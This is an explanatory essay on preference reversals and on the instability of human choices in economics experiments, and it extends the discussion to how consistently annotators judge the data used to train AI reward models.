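The Paraguayan villager had a reason to give less in 2007, because he had learned something about his partners. People also contradict themselves when they have learned nothing new. The best-studied case is preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another and then puts a higher price on the bet they turned down.

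Two psychologists, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- The P bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose one bet from each of six pairs. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 73% reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, pricing the $ bet higher. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it.

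This violates procedure invariance, and it can cost people money. Suppose Anna prefers the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If she holds the $ bet, a trader could give her the P bet in exchange for it, buy the P bet back for $4, and sell her the $ bet again for $6. She would end up with the same bet and $2 less.

### An attempt to explain the effect away

The economists Grether and Plott suspected that the psychologists had run careless experiments. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) states its aim as discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Grether and Plott considered about a dozen possible explanations, including weak incentives, indifference between the bets, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They let participants say they were indifferent, and paid one group according to a randomly drawn decision.

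They also used a procedure that gives people no reason to overstate their price. The participant names the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays it. Asking for more than the bet is worth to her can only make her miss good offers.

None of this removed the effect. Participants paid a flat fee reversed 56% of their choices of the P bet, and those who played for money reversed 70%. The answers from the group that played for money were as follows.

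| | Priced the $ bet higher | Priced the P bet higher | Same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet (99 times) | 69 | 26 | 4 |
| Chose the $ bet (174 times) | 145 | 22 | 7 |

Participants usually priced the $ bet higher whichever bet they chose. They did so 70% of the time when they chose the P bet and 83% of the time when they chose the $ bet. Knowing which bet someone chose therefore helps little in predicting which one they priced higher. Participants also chose the P bet 36% of the time but priced it higher only 18% of the time. If they made random errors equally often in both tasks, those two shares would be about equal.

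Grether and Plott conceded that the effect was real. They wrote that it seemed to go deeper than the failure of any particular theory of choice, and that perhaps even very simple decisions involved no optimisation of any kind. They did not recommend giving up the theory of preferences, because they had no replacement for it.

### Inconsistent choices or inconsistent prices

Someone whose preference reverses might have intransitive preferences, meaning that they run in a circle. For example, she might prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet. Her prices would then be accurate, and the reversal would come from her inconsistent choices. Alternatively, her choices might be consistent and her prices wrong.

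Tversky and colleagues separated these cases by adding a third kind of question. They picked a cash amount between a person's two prices and asked her to choose between each bet and the cash. Suppose Anna priced the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6, and the cash amount is $5. If she takes the $ bet over $5, and $5 over the P bet, her prices fit these choices, but her preferences are intransitive because she also chose the P bet over the $ bet. If she takes $5 over the $ bet, she overpriced that bet when she valued it at $6.

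Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. People had overpriced the $ bet in 65.5%, underpriced the P bet in 6.1%, and done both in the remaining 18.4%. Later experiments with delayed payments found much more intransitivity, so the 10% may not hold for every kind of choice. Even so, the price question itself clearly causes many of the reversals.

Tversky and colleagues explained the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so the $16 prize counts for more when Anna names a price than when she picks a bet. They found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the smaller, earlier payment but price the larger, later one higher.

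### Preferences built from the question

Scale compatibility is part of a broader account in which people construct a preference while they answer. Anna has no stored price for the $ bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that she starts from the $16 she could win and adjusts downward for the poor odds, but doesn't adjust far enough. When she chooses between the bets, she doesn't need a dollar figure, and the near-certain win stands out.

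If people construct their preferences from the cues in a question, Anna should give much the same answer when she gets the same question again in the same layout. Agreement across methods should be poor wherever the cues differ, even after correction for random error. The results on risk preference fit the second prediction, because tasks of different kinds hardly agree. They fit the first less well, because lottery scores have low reliability over the years. Explaining that requires something besides construction, such as random error or a strategy that varies from day to day.

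Preference reversal is the best evidence for construction, since experimenters have reproduced it many times, including with gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. A more extreme result has replicated less well. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered about $16. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. So people may build an answer from cues that seem relevant, such as the size of the prize, without being strongly influenced by arbitrary numbers.

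### Preferences that need practice

Plott (1996) interpreted such anomalies differently. In his discovered preference hypothesis, people have settled preferences but don't know at first how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. Their early answers are impulsive. With practice, incentives and feedback, they find out what they want, and later they also learn to allow for how other people behave.

If this is right, retest reliability should be low among beginners and high among experienced participants, and different methods should disagree at first but converge on one preference as people gain experience. Most studies of convergent validity have given people each task only once, for a few minutes, so their results would reveal little about the preferences people would settle on.

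The best evidence comes from markets. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had participants price bets in repeated auctions with real money and see the result of each round. In the first round, participants showed the usual reversals, pricing the bet they had rejected above the one they had chosen. After five rounds of one type of auction, their prices mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often.

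But people in an auction also see what others are willing to pay. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) used the term "shaping" for their finding that bids in repeated markets drifted towards the prices participants had just seen. Someone with no settled price for a bet might copy the last price she saw. Her bids would become more orderly with each round, but she would still be constructing her answers from cues, now including the market price.

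In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies – and creates new ones* (2009), Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that the usual preference reversals faded with experience, but reversals in the opposite direction then became common. If experience only helped people discover preferences they already had, it should have reduced the usual reversals without producing opposite ones.

### Choices that vary by chance or on purpose

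People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Hey and Orme (1994) gave 80 people the same 100 choices between lotteries on two occasions, and they changed about a quarter of their answers. Answers would change about this often if everyone picked their preferred lottery 85% of the time, since 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Hey (2001) later asked 53 people 100 such questions five times, on different days. Many participants' answers became less variable with repetition, but the variability did not disappear.

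If this is random error, it lowers both retest correlations and the agreement between methods, but not by enough to explain the gap between lottery tasks and self-ratings. Equal amounts of random error also cannot produce the lopsided reversals in the table above. Collins and James (2015) combine random error with a response-mode effect, so that the way people have to answer makes prices and choices diverge, and random choice adds scatter to both.

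Some of the variation seems to be deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people each question three times in a row and told them beforehand that it would be repeated. Even so, 71% gave different answers to at least one question, almost always one in which neither lottery was clearly better. When the researchers offered to let a coin decide for a small fee, 29% of participants paid at least once, which suggests that they wanted to randomize.

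A person may want to vary her answers because the experimenter pays for only one of them, chosen at random. If Anna chooses between the same two lotteries three times and picks the safe one twice, she has a two-thirds chance of playing it. Mixing her answers lets her hedge when she can't decide which lottery is better, or it may spare her the regret of having committed to the wrong one.

Deliberate variation looks just like noise to a researcher who repeats a question. The stable preference in this case is for a mix of options. If Anna likes to choose one option twice as often as the other, her individual answers will be unpredictable, but the ratio will stay the same, and a score based on many repetitions would be repeatable. Two methods should agree only if both let her mix, which a task that asks for a single price does not.

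### Imprecise numbers

The remaining explanation starts with how people perceive amounts of money. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that people take in a number with some error, much as they judge the brightness of a light, and allow for that error by shading their impression towards amounts that are usual in the situation. How strongly they respond to the actual amount is then

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

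where σ² is how much the amounts in the situation vary and ν² is the variance of the error in perceiving them, both on a logarithmic scale. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) If perception is perfect, β is 1. A person who cares only about the average payoff will take a bet with a chance p of winning more often than not if

prize / sure amount > (1/p)^(1/β)

For a coin toss and a β of 1, the prize has to be more than twice the sure amount for a person to usually choose the gamble. If the error variance is a third of σ², β is 0.75 and the prize has to be more than 2.5 times the sure amount. Anna would then usually take any sure amount above 79 euros over a coin toss for 200 euros. She took 80, which earlier implied a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 0.24, but in this model she could have made the same choice without disliking risk.

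Under the model, answers should vary from one retest to the next around a biased average, because the perceptual error is new each time. Tasks that rely on people's grasp of numbers in similar ways should agree, and their agreement could partly reflect that grasp instead of an attitude to risk. The tasks should agree poorly with self-ratings, which involve hardly any numbers. Changing the range of amounts in an experiment should change people's apparent risk aversion, because it changes σ².

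Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people to price lotteries and then to say how sure they were that each price was close to what the lottery was worth to them. The prices of less certain people varied less with the odds, so they priced lotteries relatively high when the prize was unlikely and relatively low when it was likely.

The difficulty of a comparison may also matter. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) argues that options are easier to compare when their features are similar or when one option is better in nearly every respect. A P bet is easy to price because it is almost the same as a sure $4, while a $ bet is harder because it is very unlike any sum of money. If people who are unsure of a price give one closer to the middle of the range, they will overprice the $ bet and price the P bet about right, which is the pattern Tversky and colleagues found most often.

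In the earlier comparisons of risk tasks, Holzmeister and Stefan's more numerate students chose no more consistently across tasks than the others. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, because they should have had less trouble with the numbers.

### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether some well-known attitudes to risk would appear even when there was no risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes of money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and the other 10 were empty. In the lottery, the computer would open one box at random and pay what was in it, which gave the participant a 90% chance of $25. In the "mirror" of the lottery, the boxes were the same but the computer would open all of them and pay the average, so the participant was certain to get $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount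 is a mistake, whatever the person thinks of risk.

Oprea used 12 such sets, with gains, losses or both, and had each person value the lotteries and their mirrors in random order. He focused on loss aversion and the fourfold pattern, in which people overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and do the reverse with losses. Economists usually treat both patterns as features of risk preference. Prospect theory, the model behind the λ and α estimated for the Basel and Berlin participants, accounts for both.

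Both patterns also appeared in the mirrors. Across the relevant tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. In each task, the median answer was the same for the lottery and its mirror. The size of people's deviations from the average payoff in lotteries correlated at 0.68 with the size in mirrors, or at 0.62 when Oprea counted only the net deviation in the direction prospect theory predicts. Of the 184 people in the main experiment, 82% showed the pattern in mirrors. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, as a pure taste for or against risk would imply.

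Oprea also repeated the experiment with 100 people who used the random-offer procedure from Grether and Plott's study instead of a price list. Switching methods changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and changed them in the same way for lotteries and mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what the boxes are worth, and are little evidence of how much people like risk.

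### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) re-analysed the data from *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* and argued that many participants had not understood the experiment. Simonsohn summarised their comment on the research blog Data Colada. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about the lotteries and four about the mirrors before starting, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among those who got all eight right, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, but the median valuation of the lotteries still followed prospect theory.

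They also looked for answers that made no sense under either payment rule. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants valued a 10% share or chance of $25 above a 90% one, or gave an equivalent answer, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among those who had answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% still did this. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that for mirrors, 55% put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10. The two counts presumably differ because they use different answers or definitions, but both suggest a lot of confusion.

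Confused answers are a problem here because they produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose 70% of people correctly value the mirror with 10 full boxes at $2.50, and 30% pick a value between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $5.50, more than twice the right answer. With 90 full boxes, the same group's average would be too low. People who are careless with lotteries will also be careless with mirrors, so their answers to the two will be correlated even if people value them in different ways.

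In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea showed that the result depended on using medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of the mirrors still deviated from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between valuations of mirrors and lotteries remained about as strong. About 75% of the deviations went in that direction. He also pointed out that the questions were meant to teach the payment rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on, and errors about the mirrors fell by more than half as they did so. Only 10% of participants consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries.

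His evidence about learning is convincing and makes it unlikely that most people mistook the mirrors for lotteries. The averages are much less convincing because, as in the example above, a minority of random answers can shift an average while leaving the median correct. For the sets with gains, somebody who answers at random between $0 and $25 will err in the direction of prospect theory roughly 75% to 90% of the time, because most of the scale lies on that side of the correct answer. A 75% share of such errors is therefore about what carelessness alone would produce.

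Oprea can reply that careless answers are a response to complexity, since people take shortcuts when a problem is tedious, and that they take the same shortcuts with lotteries. He also says he never claimed that lotteries and mirrors were the same, only that the same type of mistake affects both. Many readers took the paper to claim more than that. Simonsohn agrees that measurement error can be mistaken for probability weighting, but he and Oprea still disagree about how much measurement error there was in earlier, simpler experiments.

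Direct choices between two options avoid the pull towards the middle of a price list, because random answers only move the share choosing each option towards 50%. Evidence from such choices is mixed. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider (2023) in which people chose almost identically with mirrors and lotteries. Data Colada describes one by Wu in which people took more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

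*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of experiments with more than 4,000 participants, favours the critics. It compared risky choices with similar risk-free ones and checked for each task whether people had understood it. The experiments covered risk aversion over small sums and the common ratio effect. In the classic example of this effect, people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although both probabilities have just been divided by four. Both patterns were robust in the risky tasks. In the risk-free tasks, they became much weaker when the researchers made it more prominent that there was no risk, and also when they looked only at the tasks that people had understood.

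Bernheim and colleagues also found many mistakes in the risk-free tasks that their comprehension checks had missed, so passing such a check doesn't guarantee a good decision. They also question whether low confidence is a sign of error, as some of the evidence for complexity assumes. People often said they were unsure because they did not know whether the bet would pay off, or because they liked both options about equally.

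### Complexity and impatience

Time preferences raise the same issue, because few people can work out in their heads what a payment in seven months is worth today. Suppose Anna discounts at a steady 25% a year, so 100 euros is worth 98.20 euros to her today if it arrives in one month and 80 euros if it arrives in a year. She isn't sure of these values, so she moves both 30% of the way towards 60 euros and answers 86.70 and 74. An economist would calculate an annual rate of about 450% from her first answer and 35% from her second, and would wrongly conclude that she has a strong present bias, even though her discount rate is constant.

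In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea used a "mirror" of choices about delayed money that involved no delay or risk. They told people that a sum would shrink by a certain percentage in each of several steps, and that they would receive what was left immediately. People could work out the correct value with arithmetic, yet their errors looked like extreme short-run impatience and hyperbolic discounting. Those who made larger errors also tended to show more of both in ordinary choices about delayed money.

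The objections to Oprea's mirrors apply here too, since careless people could do badly in both tasks, and the researchers also relied on people's reported uncertainty. Complexity also doesn't obviously explain why Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias for food and other direct rewards than for money, which calls for the most arithmetic. But it could plausibly explain the enormous annual rates that short delays produce. It would also explain why Wölbert and Riedl's students gave repeatable answers about delayed money that were unrelated to how patient they thought they were, since a person's way of simplifying a sum can be quite stable.

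### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when an experimenter repeats a question, lets people practise, or points out a contradiction.

| Explanation | Same question again straight away | Practice with feedback | Seeing one's own contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed preference | Much the same answer, if the cues are the same | Answers follow the cues in the feedback | Either answer may give way, depending on how the experimenter presents it |
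| Discovered preference | Varied at first, steady later | Methods converge on one answer and stay there | Beginners revise towards what experienced people choose |
| Random error | Varied, without a pattern | Less variation if people pay more attention | People correct the slip |
| Deliberate variation | Varied even when people know it is a repeat | Variation persists | People keep both answers |
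| Imprecise processing | Varied, around a biased average | Bias shrinks as the numbers become familiar | People correct it if the arithmetic becomes clear |

Most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants gave different answers to the same question within a minute or so, which is evidence against any account in which the cues fully determine the answer. People with an imprecise grasp of the amounts would also vary their answers. Imprecision makes it harder to explain why some participants paid for a coin toss, but they were a minority.

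Practice helps more when people experience the outcomes. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) gave people repeated choices of the kind that produce the common ratio effect and similar violations of expected utility. Participants' choices moved further towards expected utility when they played out each choice and saw the result than when they could only think about the choices. This fits both discovered preferences and imprecise processing. To separate the two, a researcher could train people with information that makes the amounts easier to grasp without revealing outcomes, such as the average payoff of each lottery. If imprecise processing is the cause, this training should remove much of the apparent risk aversion, whereas people who really dislike risk should keep choosing the safer option.

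People notice contradictions that cost them money. Chu and Chu (1990) traded with students whose preferences reversed, much as the trader did with Anna, and the reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. In an earlier experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), similar trading narrowed the gaps between people's prices but did not make reversals less frequent. Even when the reversals stop, the students may only have learned to avoid being exploited, and their answers could be consistent but still arbitrary.

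Without threatening losses, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then showed them where their choices broke those rules and let them change either the choices or the rules. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that they saw the originals as mistakes. But Slovic and Tversky (1974) had found that most people who broke one such rule stuck to their choices after reading arguments on both sides, and few participants in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment wanted to change theirs. People may be readier to give up a choice when they have already endorsed the rule it breaks. In that case, the order of the questions also affects which of their two answers they keep.

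## How stable the human judgments used to train AI systems are

Companies that build chatbots also collect people's choices and ratings and treat them as evidence of what people want. Suppose Anna is paid to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company uses her choices and many other people's to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. If people rate single answers instead, the program learns to predict the ratings. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

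Hardly anybody checks whether an annotator (a person who judges the answers) would pick the same answer a week later. A second judgment of an old pair of answers costs as much as a first judgment of a new pair, and the new pair gives the reward model more variety to learn from. Published datasets rarely allow a check afterwards. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares groups of annotators, the HelpSteer2 dataset contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. MultiPref has four judgments of each comparison, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. Researchers can use these to measure how often annotators disagree with each other, but not how often an annotator would change their own answer.

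### Who should get the kidney

The best data on repeated judgments concern moral choices that researchers might use to train an AI system, rather than chatbot answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and repeated six cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the case, and 86% to 88% of the time when the case was controversial. Participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so misclicks explain little of the inconsistency.

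Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life to be gained and the number of dependents. Participants made 60 choices in each session. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Another 823 passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. If they were less careful, the results overstate how stable people's judgments are.

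For each repeated case, Keswani and colleagues calculated

response stability = times the person gave her more common answer / times she saw the case

If a person sees a case ten times and picks the same patient eight times, their response stability is 0.8. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their more common answer, depending on the case.

The 20% deviation rate is more than halfway to random answering. Someone who tosses a coin every time will still have a more common answer by luck, and will deviate from it only about 34% of the time over six showings, or 38% over ten. If Anna gives her usual answer 80% of the time, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

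People changed their choices least when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the facts were evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues measured how hard each case was for each person. They used the person's other choices to estimate how much weight she gave each fact, then calculated the gap between the two patients' total scores, with a smaller gap meaning a harder choice. Response stability was lower for harder cases and for people who took more facts into account.

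Keswani and colleagues concluded that the changes are not just random noise. But their finding that more answers changed in hard cases doesn't show this, because random error of the kind in Holt and Laury's rule would have the same effect.

### Whether people changed their rule

A person could also change how she decides, for example by starting to care more about waiting time. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, and had the models predict 10,000 new choices. They measured how often two sessions' models agreed, beyond what chance would produce:

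model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of the choices and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.7.

Model stability was lower when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement between models was not due to the length of the gap. Much of it is probably estimation error, since 60 inconsistent choices are not many for estimating eight weights. People with unstable answers also tended to have unstable models (a correlation of 0.65), as we would expect if random answers affected both.

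The researchers split people at the median of each measure. The 153 people who were unstable on both seemed to change the weights they gave to different facts considerably, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total change. But that total sums the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall, and it will rise for anyone whose estimated weights are noisy.

The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as the discovered preference hypothesis would predict. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't show which explanation is right. But an AI system that learned from these people should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that came from working out what mattered.

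Unstable people were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everybody's choices together, the gap was 5 points. The networks may still have learned the right preferences. If Anna gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a network that always predicts her usual answer will still mispredict about a fifth of her choices.

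In three of four tests, the networks' error rates for the most unstable group rose with the number of choices made since training. This is the better evidence of change, because random error at a constant rate would not cause such a rise. Either these people's preferences were changing or they were answering more carelessly as the study went on.

### Similar prompts, different scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) made the broader claim that many of the responses used in RLHF may not reflect preferences at all. They looked for accidental repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were.

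The researchers measured how similar prompts were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The maximum similarity was 1. They kept pairs that the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

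Neither figure comes from a true retest. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt was identical but the chatbot's response was different. Someone who gets a good answer and then a bad one to the same question should score them differently.

The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers included. In a wider pool with the same similarity threshold of 0.9, 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent. The share was nearly the same at thresholds of 0.6 (54.0%) and 1 (54.8%), so the similarity of two prompts barely predicts how similar the scores will be. The average difference reported for the 683 pairs, 23.7 points, is also hard to reconcile with a rate of 19.9%. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 58 points on average.

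In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, which supplied 392 of the observations, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so people were right to score the two differently. In the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These three pairs are better evidence that wording matters, but there are only three of them, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the prompts.

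Embedding similarity is a rough measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people judge 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning, and these judgments correlated only 0.42 with embedding similarity. They used a different embedding program and longer texts, so the figure may not apply exactly to the prompts in PluriHarms.

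### Forty-four identical repeats

Among the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 had the same prompt, the same response and the same chatbot. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are real contradictions, but the researchers selected them because the scores conflicted, so they don't show how often people contradict themselves. At most 591 of the 683 pairs could have been identical in all three respects, so at least 7% of identical pairs got conflicting scores. The exact rate depends on how many identical pairs got similar scores.

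Accidental repeats are also an unrepresentative sample, because people often type "Hello" more than once but rarely retype a carefully worded question about politics. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks or similar messages. Only four involved contested values, although Ghafouri and colleagues are most concerned about value judgments.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion to report, and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like mistakes in the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The researchers made these assignments themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They classed all the cases with greetings and similar content as non-attitudes and took this as support for the scheme. But they had already decided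 that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so the result largely follows from how they sorted the cases.

An annotator might have scored a greeting relative to the other answers she had just seen, or scored it carelessly. Several of the conflicting scores quoted are exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which suggests that annotators skipped the question rather than changed their minds.

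### What the filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels in PluriHarms. They calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by how much the scores varied across randomly chosen prompts. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

This filter isn't a retest either, because it compares a person's scores across different prompts. Suppose Anna thinks it is harmless to ask how a school records grades but dangerous to ask for pupils' personal details. Her scores for privacy prompts will vary widely because she distinguishes between them, and the filter may remove her for it, while someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 will look perfectly consistent.

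The half of annotators with low ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the half with high ratios. Removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 points that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as a shift caused by filtering.

They also report that filtering flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators and compared their labels with those of panels drawn from everyone. The label changed for 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when it came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts and 17 would be only about 11%. Borderline labels can also flip by chance in small panels, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would make the results more informative.

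### Their critics' case

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss six alternative views, including the view that more elaborate statistical models of noise could handle the problem. They reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from an answer that depends on wording, and that inconsistent annotators are systematically more lenient. The first point seems right, but the second relies on the ratio, which may reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts.

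Inattention is another possible explanation for a good part of the 44 cases. The researchers reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks. But someone can pass an obvious check and still skim a greeting, and Bernheim and colleagues found many mistakes that comprehension checks had missed.

Supporters of retests have a stronger reply to the objection that retests cost too much. Having annotators judge 5% of the items twice would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. That would be enough to identify people who answer almost at random, but not to show why they do.

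Others hold that existing methods work well enough when many judgments are averaged, that the problem may be rare in practice, or that human feedback will matter less as developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common the problem is or how much it affects finished models. They also leave open whether filtering annotators improves a reward model.

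### A retest with chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct retest. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

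The ten participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 78%, but they come from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is greater. Participants could also say the second time that the answers were about the same, so in some of the other 24 cases their preference may have weakened rather than reversed.

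When people first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they first called it "slightly better". The difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small, but it fits the kidney studies, in which people changed their answers more often when the choice was close.

The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference, and it predicted 73% of the choices correctly. If people repeat such choices 74% of the time, a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right about 85% of the time, so the 27% error rate comes partly from the reward model and partly from people's inconsistency.

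### Ratings or choices

Ratings have the added problem that people use the same scale differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the same outputs from eight AI systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their ratings correlated at 0.17 to 0.18. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and also penalises differences in level, was 0.014, or practically no agreement. A reward model trained on such ratings could mostly reflect who rated each answer rather than how good it was.

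Asking annotators to choose between two answers avoids this, since a generous annotator is generous to both. But their choice doesn't show whether the answer they prefer is good.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices. Fifteen art experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, rating each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and also choosing between pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured the experts' agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was higher for choices (0.795) than for ratings (0.697).

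Each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once, so the rankings based on choices should contain less random error. Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments. But that advantage is in agreement between people, which a method could increase by drawing everyone's attention to the same obvious feature. The study doesn't show whether one expert would repeat her choices more consistently than her ratings.

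Ratings and rankings from the same annotators can also contradict each other. In earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, Bansal and colleagues found that they disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. An annotator who rates one answer 4 and another 3, but picks the second when she sees them side by side, violates procedure invariance, much as people do in preference reversals. Some of this disagreement must be random error, however.

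### Which figures compare with the economic ones

Repeated choices between two options are the closest match. The table puts the results and those from Hey and Orme's repeated lotteries in a common form, on the assumption that everyone is equally consistent. If people differ in consistency, the calculated repetition rates are slightly too low.

| Study | Choice between | Gives the usual answer | Same answer on a repeat |
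|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Orme | lotteries | about 85% (calculated) | about 75% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial cases | kidney patients | 82% to 90% | about 70% to 82% (calculated) |
| Keswani and colleagues | kidney patients | 80% to 94% | about 68% to 89% (calculated) |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | chatbot answers | about 80% (calculated) | 68% |

People therefore seem to be about as consistent in these judgments as in choices between lotteries. The comparison is approximate because each researcher decided how many close choices to include, and people change their answers more often on close choices in any subject.

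These percentages can't be compared with the reliabilities of 0.25 for behavioural measures of risk preference and 0.61 for self-ratings, because reliability depends on lasting differences between people. Suppose 95% of people pick the first patient on each occasion, and chance alone determines who is in the other 5%. About 90% of people will give the same answer both times, but the test-retest correlation will be zero.

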